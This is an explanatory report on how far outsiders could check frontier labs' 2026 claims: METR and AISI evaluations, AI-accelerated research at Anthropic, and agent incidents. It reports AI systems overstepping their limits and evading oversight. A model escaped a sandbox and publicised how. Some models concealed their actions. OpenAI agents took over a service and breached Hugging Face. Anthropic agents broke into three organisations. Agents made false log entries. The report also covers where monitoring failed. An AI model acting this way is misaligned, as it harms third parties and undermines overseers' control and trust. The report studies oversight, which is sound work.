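Here *p* is the chance of success at a task that takes an expert *t* hours, *h* is the time horizon (the task length at which *p* is one half), and *k* is how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours), according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The interval is wide because a precise estimate requires enough tasks that the model fails about half the time, and METR had few tasks that were long enough. METR had already warned in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), published the same month as the test, that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Fixing one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

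The result is good evidence that the model could complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert a full working day. It is weaker evidence of a jump over Opus 4.6, whose horizon of about 12 hours falls inside the interval. METR added the result to its public chart on 8 May, more than a month after the test.

Some outsiders had tried to predict the horizon without access to the model. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared METR's results for 19 earlier models with their general capability scores and predicted 16 hours. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead used the rise in Anthropic's own capability index, which it converted into 2.86 doublings since Opus 4.6:

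12 hours × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours

The higher prediction is more than five times the lower one. METR's result doesn't confirm the lower prediction, because 16 hours was the lowest value METR thought likely. It doesn't quite refute the higher one either, because METR had tested a weaker version than the one Anthropic announced. Outsiders could not agree on how large the advance was, even with a very detailed system card.

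In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. On AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

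Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. In May, AISI tested a newer version, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). That difference alone could be chance, but the newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

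The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had weak security and no defenders. Quinn notes in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Outside testers also found that an early version could not discover a new way out of a properly configured sandbox, an isolated computer meant to contain the model.

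Two days after the release of Fable 5, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit known flaws. Someone extrapolating from public models would have expected this level of skill around November 2026. Anthropic therefore knew privately for six weeks about a much larger advance than six weeks of ordinary progress would bring.

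It was harder to tell how much better the model was at finding new flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and that much extra searching might have found many of the same flaws with older models. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The curl developers had already used several other AI tools, and their lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better.

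### What readers could check in the system card

Anthropic's claims about cyberattacks were the easiest to check, because AISI and the Glasswing partners could use the model and publish what they found. Readers had to rely much more on Anthropic's word about whether AI was speeding up the company's own research.

The company's safety policy sets a threshold for this, which a model crosses if it can compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it. It could no longer rely on its automated research tasks, because recent models did too well on them. It looked instead for an acceleration in its AECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks:

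*slope ratio* = recent yearly rise in the score / earlier yearly rise in the score

The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic divided the recent period from the earlier one. Outsiders could repeat the method with public benchmarks but couldn't reproduce the numbers, because most of the hundreds of benchmarks in the AECI were internal. Anthropic acknowledged that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could change the result.

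Progress had apparently sped up, and Anthropic then had to show that AI was not the main cause. It interviewed the researchers responsible for the gains it could identify and concluded that AI had not helped much with them. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal sensitive research. It gave some external reviewers more information, but everyone else learned only that an important unpublished method existed.

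Anthropic also argued that making researchers more productive does not speed up progress by the same amount, since they still need computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic thought that the roughly fourfold gain its staff reported would have to be about ten times larger to double the pace of progress. Suppose that

*speed-up in progress* = (*gain in productivity*)^*e*

with a constant *e*. If a gain of 40 doubles progress, *e* is about 0.19, and a gain of 4 speeds progress up by only about 1.3 times. The conclusion depends heavily on *e*, but Anthropic did not give its value or the evidence for it alongside the claim, so readers could not test the argument.

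Anthropic's final judgement rested mainly on its staff's experience with the model. In a survey of 18 of them, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. The company suspected that these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the respondents, but it didn't. It said it was less confident in its conclusion than for any earlier model.

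First-hand experience wasn't always reliable either. In the first weeks of internal use, staff made several claims that the model had produced a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or that the model had carried out a human's plan. An outsider who heard only the early claims would have overestimated the model.

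Evidence about misbehaviour was the hardest to obtain without access to Anthropic's own records. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one test, the model escaped from a sandbox as instructed and then, without being asked, posted details of how it had escaped on public websites. The 24-hour review had not caught the most worrying behaviour. Some outside users also had these earlier versions through a small pilot, which produced no reports of serious incidents.

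Anthropic could find rare events because it automatically scanned a very large amount of its own use of the model. It found clear cases of the model covering up its actions in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. At a rate of exactly one in a million, an outsider who examined 10,000 sessions would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one case, so temporary access to the model would not have been enough to check the claim.

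Staff could also study activity inside the model that does not appear in its answers. In about 29% of the transcripts from their main set of behaviour tests, they found signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested. People reading only the transcripts would often have missed this.

Readers also depended on Anthropic's wording. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the system card, Anthropic clarified that its red team had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. An outside reader who misunderstood the original version would have had no way to discover this.

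### Whether labs will hold models back for longer

The most obvious reason to withhold a model is to prevent misuse. In August 2025, AI Frontiers suggested giving unreleased models to security firms so they could fix flaws before attackers got similar tools, and Project Glasswing did roughly this. A comparable model was released publicly nine weeks later, so fear of misuse doesn't have to keep a model private for long. Anthropic had planned to block prohibited cyberattack requests in its generally available models. A lab that couldn't find effective safeguards might need more time.

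A lab may also want to keep a model for its own research. Stix and colleagues argued in April 2025 that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers at these companies. A lab that automates their work could improve its models faster and use the better models to automate still more. Selling access would give competitors the same help. Google's engineers use an internal coding assistant trained on the company's private data, which AI Frontiers cited as an early example of a tool that gives only its developer an advantage.

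Researchers have mentioned both motives in interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier labs. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep models capable of research internal, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The table shows how many interviews included each reason.

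| Reason | Favours | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | Withholding | 12 |
| Saving limited computing power for research | Withholding | 10 |
| Security, including fear of distillation | Withholding | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investment | Release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Release | 7 |
| The company's business model and culture | Release | 6 |
| Value of letting outside specialists use the model | Release | 4 |
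| Secrets get out anyway | Release | 3 |

A lab can use the same chips to serve customers or to run experiments. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might produce as much AI research as $1 million in salaries. A startup founder replied, in effect, that labs have to raise billions of dollars every year and need growing revenue to persuade investors. Both could be right at different times. A lab with plenty of money could afford to keep its best model to itself, while one about to raise funds would have more reason to sell access to it.

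These interviews are more useful for understanding motives than for predicting what labs will do. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of the participants through their own contacts. They used Claude to sort the answers about release into categories. Their abstract gives a higher count for a broader question, with 17 of 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves.

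Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview fits several of these motives. The company cited the risk of misuse, but it also wrote in a leaked draft that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release. Withholding the model also made it harder for rivals to distil, while Anthropic's own staff used it widely. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

Leaks make it hard to hide a model's existence for long. News of Mythos Preview came out a month after staff started using it. AI Frontiers describes more serious lapses, including a 2023 breach in which a hacker read OpenAI employees' internal discussions about model design. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. A leaked document can reveal a model, but outsiders can't use the model unless someone also leaks or steals access.

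Buck and Anders point out that the competitive pressure to release models might ease if a company's AI sped up its research enough to put it clearly ahead. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview did not speed up its research that much. A lab would benefit much more from keeping a later model that doubled the pace of its research, and outsiders would then have to rely on the lab's account of how fast it was moving.

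## The agent incidents of 2026: when labs learned late about their own systems

A lab can only report what its staff have noticed about its models. In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into outside computer systems without permission, or tried to. In at least two of these incidents, the lab took more than a month to find out. In another, the victim announced the attack before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

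### Who knew first

Only the month is public for some events, so the table gives those intervals as ranges. Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over.

| Incident | When it happened | When the lab knew | When outsiders knew | Intervals | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: breaches of three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (victims), 30 July (public) | 12 to 16 weeks from the earliest breach to discovery, then 6 days to publication | Ignorance on both sides, then a lead for the lab |
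| Google: a similar incident | May | Unclear | September | 3 to 5 months from the incident to Google's confirmation | Impossible to say without the date Google knew |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September (US government) | 6 to 11 weeks to discovery, then 10 to 40 days until the government heard | Apparently ignorance on both sides, then a lead for the lab |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face intrusion | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 7 days from the end of the attack to discovery, 4 days after the victim's announcement | A lead for outsiders |

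OpenAI's admission of its part in the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to look for breaches of its own. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after the admission, and had found all three breaches by the next day. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. For about three months after the earliest breach, apparently neither Anthropic nor the victim knew about it.

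In the Medicare case, OpenAI's lead over the government lasted 10 to 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. Officials had no reason to check the portal during that time unless they had noticed the activity themselves.

In the Google case, the length of the lead depends on the middle date, when Google's staff found out. If they knew in May, they were at least three months ahead of the public, but if they found out in September, they had almost no lead.

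Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed the intrusion into its systems in the week of 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack but that the company did not know which model was involved. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards broken or an open-weight one without any. The main model involved was instead an OpenAI research model that only a few people at the company used and that OpenAI never meant to release.

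On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems set off a separate investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), drawing on OpenAI's 5 August talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that on 20 July OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials they had found. They learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

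Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own records. Each company therefore had part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker only when they combined it. OpenAI (2026) told the public the next day. Outsiders' four-day lead was partial, since they knew about the attack but not who was behind it.

### What some OpenAI staff had already seen

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May, about six and a half weeks before the intrusion, an internal team noticed agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.

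Two more warnings came before the intrusion. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes an alert on 27 June that responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders found that agents had gained control of it. OpenAI removed the agents' access and made repairs, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July, four days before the intrusion.

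Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not understand the significance of the agents' communication, which another team had seen in May.

These early signs were private, and an outsider who had known about them in June would have had good reason to doubt that OpenAI could contain its agents. A few employees on an internal team saw the weakness in OpenAI's controls about ten weeks before the public got a dated account of it on 5 August. The company as a whole, however, learned of the result four days after Hugging Face did.

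In this case, a team knew something important that the leaders of the response did not. This complicates Buck and Anders' assumption that knowledge increases with seniority, though the assumption may still hold on average. An insider's reassurance is worth less if they have not heard from the people who saw the problem.

OpenAI's pause of a long-horizon model, one designed to work on a task for a long time, is a simpler example of a lab knowing more than outsiders. OpenAI disclosed the pause on 20 July, after it had ended. During the pause, staff knew that the company had stopped using a type of model that is especially hard to supervise, but outsiders judging OpenAI's safety did not. On the day of the disclosure, OpenAI's security staff were discovering that other agents had attacked Hugging Face.

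### Records that nobody had read

Anthropic had had the evidence of its three breaches since the tests took place. Once staff knew what to look for, they searched 141,006 test runs and found it in two days. Before 23 July, an Anthropic employee could have sincerely but wrongly said that no Claude model had broken into a real company during testing.

Anthropic's automatic scans had caught very rare misbehaviour by Mythos Preview during internal use. But the company admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

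A sample can easily miss events this rare. Suppose that reviewers check a random share *s* of all runs and recognise every breach they come across. If *k* runs contain a breach, the chance of finding at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

Six of the runs Anthropic searched contained a breach, four from one incident and one from each of two others. A 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, but only about a 0.3% chance of including a run from all three incidents. Anthropic did not say how large its samples were.

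OpenAI had a similar gap. It monitored its models' written reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and much less in research tests. It claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve those monitors, so they may be worse at catching misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

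Reading every transcript is not realistic. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, many several million tokens long. If the average was two million tokens, one person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need roughly 65 years to read them all.

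The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents to read for them. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as missing a large amount of the data for a chart. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misrepresented what it read. METR also estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries made by the original agents, although all the false entries it found were small tests and easy to spot.

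OpenAI also had trouble keeping track of the model itself. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work on the family of models behind the attack. On 29 July they found and shut down another version that was still in use.

Staff can be just as late to learn what happened during training. Anthropic tries to avoid putting pressure on models' written reasoning during training, but it discovered that a fraction of its training runs had done so by accident. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of the tasks in use. Automated monitors had correctly flagged some faulty tasks, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms. If an outsider had asked about its training before these checks, Anthropic might have answered honestly but incorrectly.

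### What only the labs could explain

Hugging Face announced the attack first but needed OpenAI to explain it. Hugging Face could still reconstruct a great deal by itself. Its later account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these from logs the agents had left on an outside service and matched them with its own records.

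None of this identified the model or explained why it had attacked. OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning and training history. Its staff found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The victims could not have discovered this from their own logs.

The outside investigators also depended on OpenAI's records. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that sent them and estimated that it now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main communication channel. The improvement is a good sign of cooperation, but a report based on the first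 set would have missed much of the evidence.

OpenAI also decided what the investigation would cover. METR gives the period as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July, the dates of nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed. The investigation did not cover the warning signs in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR said that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

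Outsiders have better records when they run the test themselves. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. But an outside tester still can't see how the lab trained the model, so it may know about an incident before the lab does and be unable to explain what caused it.

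How OpenAI's training contributed to the attack is the hardest part to investigate from outside. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that independent researchers examine whether particular training runs encouraged an agent's misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months and would require deep access to the lab. Until outsiders get that access, they have to rely on OpenAI's own explanation.

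## METR inside Anthropic in 2026: what private data changed

In August 2026, the month it reported on the Hugging Face attack, METR began a much longer study at Anthropic. The study examined how fast the company's models were improving and how much of that came from using AI to do AI research. METR published the results on 5 November. Within the same two-month period it also published a test of Claude Opus 5.5 and an update on public models, for which it had much less access. Together the three come close to an experiment on how private information changes an outsider's judgement, because one organisation studied related questions with different evidence.

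### What METR could see

| Assessment | Published in 2026 | What METR worked with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 before release | 22 September | The model, through an API (an interface for sending it requests), for ten business days |
| Speed of progress at Anthropic | 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks |
| Abilities of public models relevant to AI research | 20 November | Models that the public can use |

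The comparison has flaws. METR already had staff at Anthropic when it tested Opus 5.5, and by 20 November it knew what the private data showed. The questions also differed, because a test of Opus 5.5 can show what one model does, but not how soon a better one will follow or whether AI helped to build it. The study published on 5 November allows better comparisons. Readers can compare its main estimate with an earlier one that left out the newest unreleased models, and METR compared the public and private versions of an Anthropic report.

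METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work done between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 person-weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

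According to METR's summary, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount spent running agents on them. METR also saw how efficiently Anthropic's pretraining and reinforcement learning had used computing power over the years, how much computing power went into each kind of training, and how many people worked at the company. It saw records of the code staff had written and their spending on AI agents, as well as surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them. METR's staff met frequently with the two Anthropic researchers METR considered best informed about measuring the speed-up.

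Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some subjects for the same reason. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. In September, METR could query a model itself. For the longer study, it had extensive records of models it could not query, so it had to rely on Anthropic's researchers to explain any odd scores.

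### How METR measured the acceleration

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on "well-specified" tasks, those where a program or another model can grade the result, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This was a judgement based on all the evidence they saw, and they wrote that a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Chan and Huamani report some disagreement within the team in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

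The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The basic method is to plot each model's score against the date it became available and fit two straight lines that meet at a break, here October 2025. If *τ* is the date of the break and *S*₀ is the score on the trend at that date, the lines are

*S*(*t*) = *S*₀ + *b*₁(*t* − *τ*) before the break

*S*(*t*) = *S*₀ + *b*₂(*t* − *τ*) after the break

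The acceleration is the ratio of the two slopes, *b*₂ / *b*₁. An unreleased model has no release date, so METR could use the day most Anthropic employees got access to it.

METR estimated the ratio at 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, gives the recent slope on METR's graph as 29 points a year, so the earlier slope must have been about 15:

29 / 1.9 ≈ 15.3 points a year

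At the new rate, Anthropic gains as many points in a year as it used to gain in almost two.

The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models belong in the fit or how to put tasks of different difficulty on one scale. Nobody can observe difficulty directly, so whoever builds the index has to assume how it is distributed. If the hardest tasks are further apart than assumed, a model that starts to solve them has improved by more than its score suggests. When METR tried other assumptions, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

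METR also repeated the calculation with models from all developers and got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 could be misleading.

METR listed other possible errors in both directions. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later pace look fast. The AECI also favours tasks that are easy to check, so the models may have improved less at messier work. On the other hand, the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased again.

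### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The difference of about 0.2 means a little over two extra months of progress, at the old rate, each year. It is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate, whose interval includes 1.7.

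The newer models mattered more for distinguishing a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration. One unusually good model can make progress look faster for a while even if the underlying pace has not changed. Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year, and a single model adds a jump of 7 points before the old pace resumes. A year after the break, scores have risen 22 points instead of 15, so the pace appears to be about 1.5 times the old one. After two years, they have risen 37 points instead of 30, and the ratio has fallen to about 1.2. If the pace itself had doubled, the ratio would stay at 2.

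Claude Mythos Preview was the obvious candidate for a jump in progress. Mowshowitz writes that someone who knew only the public models could have argued that progress jumped with Mythos and otherwise continued as before. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. METR concluded more cautiously that they make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. dprkay, who worried that METR's trend lines framed the data too strongly, had Opus 5.5 redraw the graph in several ways and suspected that there had been both a jump and a lasting change. The scores fitted a jump at Mythos fairly well if the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one, which is still a substantial acceleration.

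The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and claimed that the acceleration is visible only when the internal models are included. This exaggerates, since Anthropic had already estimated 1.7 without the newest ones. The private scores raised the existing estimate and made it harder to dismiss.

METR's report calls these models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. All three were still unreleased when METR published the report, so the release lags in the table are minimums. The Indian Express gives only the month in which Anthropic finished training each model, so each lag is calculated from both the latest and earliest days on which training could have ended.

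| Model | Training finished in 2026 | Minimum release lag, as of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | July | 97 to 127 days |
| Model 3 | August or September | 36 to 96 days |
| Model 4 | September or October | 5 to 65 days |

Readers can't easily tell whether Anthropic has released any of them since, because the names are not the company's internal code names. Model 2 may never be released. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in August that Anthropic had no plans to release it.

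Outsiders learned that Model 2 existed two to six weeks after its training ended, which was no longer than the delay for Mythos Preview. Anthropic disclosed on 14 August that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). But by November, Anthropic's lead in access to the model was already more than three months.

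A long release lag can come with only a small gap in ability. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's graph as two public models, and guessed that each was built on the same pretrained model as the public one with its date. The unreleased versions scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If the guess is right, customers had something almost as good at the same time. Model 4 scored high enough that dprkay assumed it belonged to the larger Mythos family.

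METR also identified an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022. It could be the one an employee compared to ChatGPT in the press interview published in 2023, but the name "Unreleased 2022" isn't enough to confirm it.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the simplest explanation, had not caused the acceleration. It needed figures that Anthropic does not publish to reach this conclusion. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but had substantial doubts about this number. Anthropic's own researchers disagreed with one another about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

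If the pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast:

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

The interviews suggest how this could happen. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR heard that AI mainly assisted human researchers, although there were signs that models would soon contribute more on their own.

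Staff gave much larger estimates of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because staff answered quickly by choosing an emoji.

Anthropic's estimate from April, that a 40-fold gain in productivity would double the pace of progress, gives a way to compare the polls with METR's result. That estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19, so a 12-fold gain would speed up progress by

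12^0.19 ≈ 1.6

This is close to METR's estimate of AI's contribution, even though 12 and 2 look far apart. The agreement proves little, because one number comes from a casual poll and the other from an assumption that Anthropic did not publicly justify.

The most important question for the next few years is whether the acceleration will continue as better models speed up work on their successors. METR looked for bottlenecks that might prevent this over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, of computing power for training or experiments, or of new ideas for algorithms, and found no evidence of a significant one. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. With less access, METR might have settled on one of its earlier views.

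### What Anthropic had already said

By the time METR's study appeared, Anthropic had made several public statements about how AI was affecting its research. The first was in its February Risk Report, one of its regular accounts of the dangers its models pose. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research in May and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, but METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

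Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's position was that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR could compare this with a private version of the report, in which Brinsa says Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

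METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

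The public sentence was not clearly false, since 1.97 is less than 2 and the sentence described AI's own contribution, which would be about 1.8 based on METR's figures for October. But readers of the public version could not have known how close to 2 the company's estimate was, or that the company thought it might already have passed that point. This matters because a doubled pace is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

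METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Private information changed METR's view of the immediate danger much less than its view of how close the models were to that threshold.

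Anthropic's later statements were closer to METR's result.

| Statement in 2026 | What it estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Public Risk Report, August | AI's effect on research speed | Significant, but below 2 |
| Private Risk Report | AI's effect on research speed | Just below 2, possibly above |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | Speed-up | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Growth in AECI against its earlier rate | About 1.7 |
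| METR, November | Growth in AECI against its earlier rate | 1.9 |
| METR, November | Overall pace on well-specified tasks | About 2 |

The rows don't all measure the same thing, but someone who believed Anthropic's public statements would already have expected a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times. METR's number was at the top of that range. The study mainly gave that reader independent confirmation and a reason to think the acceleration would last, while someone who distrusted Anthropic's figures learned more from it.

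In September, Anthropic also published an R&D Automation Index, its estimate of the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

Leading a quarter of the work would not be enough to double the pace by itself. Suppose that the 26% used to take 26% of everyone's time, and that Claude now does it instantly while the remaining work takes as long as before. The speed-up would be

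1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

To get near 2, AI would also have to help considerably with the work that people still lead, and METR's interviewees said it did. Benjamin Todd, a writer Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and predicted that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with almost complete automation plausible by the end of that year. His forecast assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to hand over as the first quarter of it was.

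### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on missing evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

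METR said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outside experts might have interpreted it differently, but they could not see it. METR warned that readers would have to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

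Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in his statement on 5 November, which ETV Bharat reproduces. He argued that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing, though he thought it had made the right choice.

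The argument has some merit. Even OpenAI's brief description of o1 showed competitors which approach to take. A detailed list of the techniques that worked at Anthropic could save a rival many failed experiments.

But it does not obviously justify everything that Anthropic removed. KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Such estimates reveal much less about how to achieve the acceleration than a description of the methods would. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for caution, since it was planning to sell shares to the public later in November. Outsiders cannot judge how much each reason mattered without seeing what the company removed.

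The missing evidence on bottlenecks is especially important because, if METR had published its analysis, specialists in chips or training data could have looked for limits that METR's staff had overlooked. Readers have only METR's conclusion that it found no bottlenecks and its warning that it might have missed some.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if the report could not have appeared without them. He also suggested that Congress should demand the full version, following a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. If members of Congress kept it confidential, they could check METR's reasoning without every competitor seeing the evidence.

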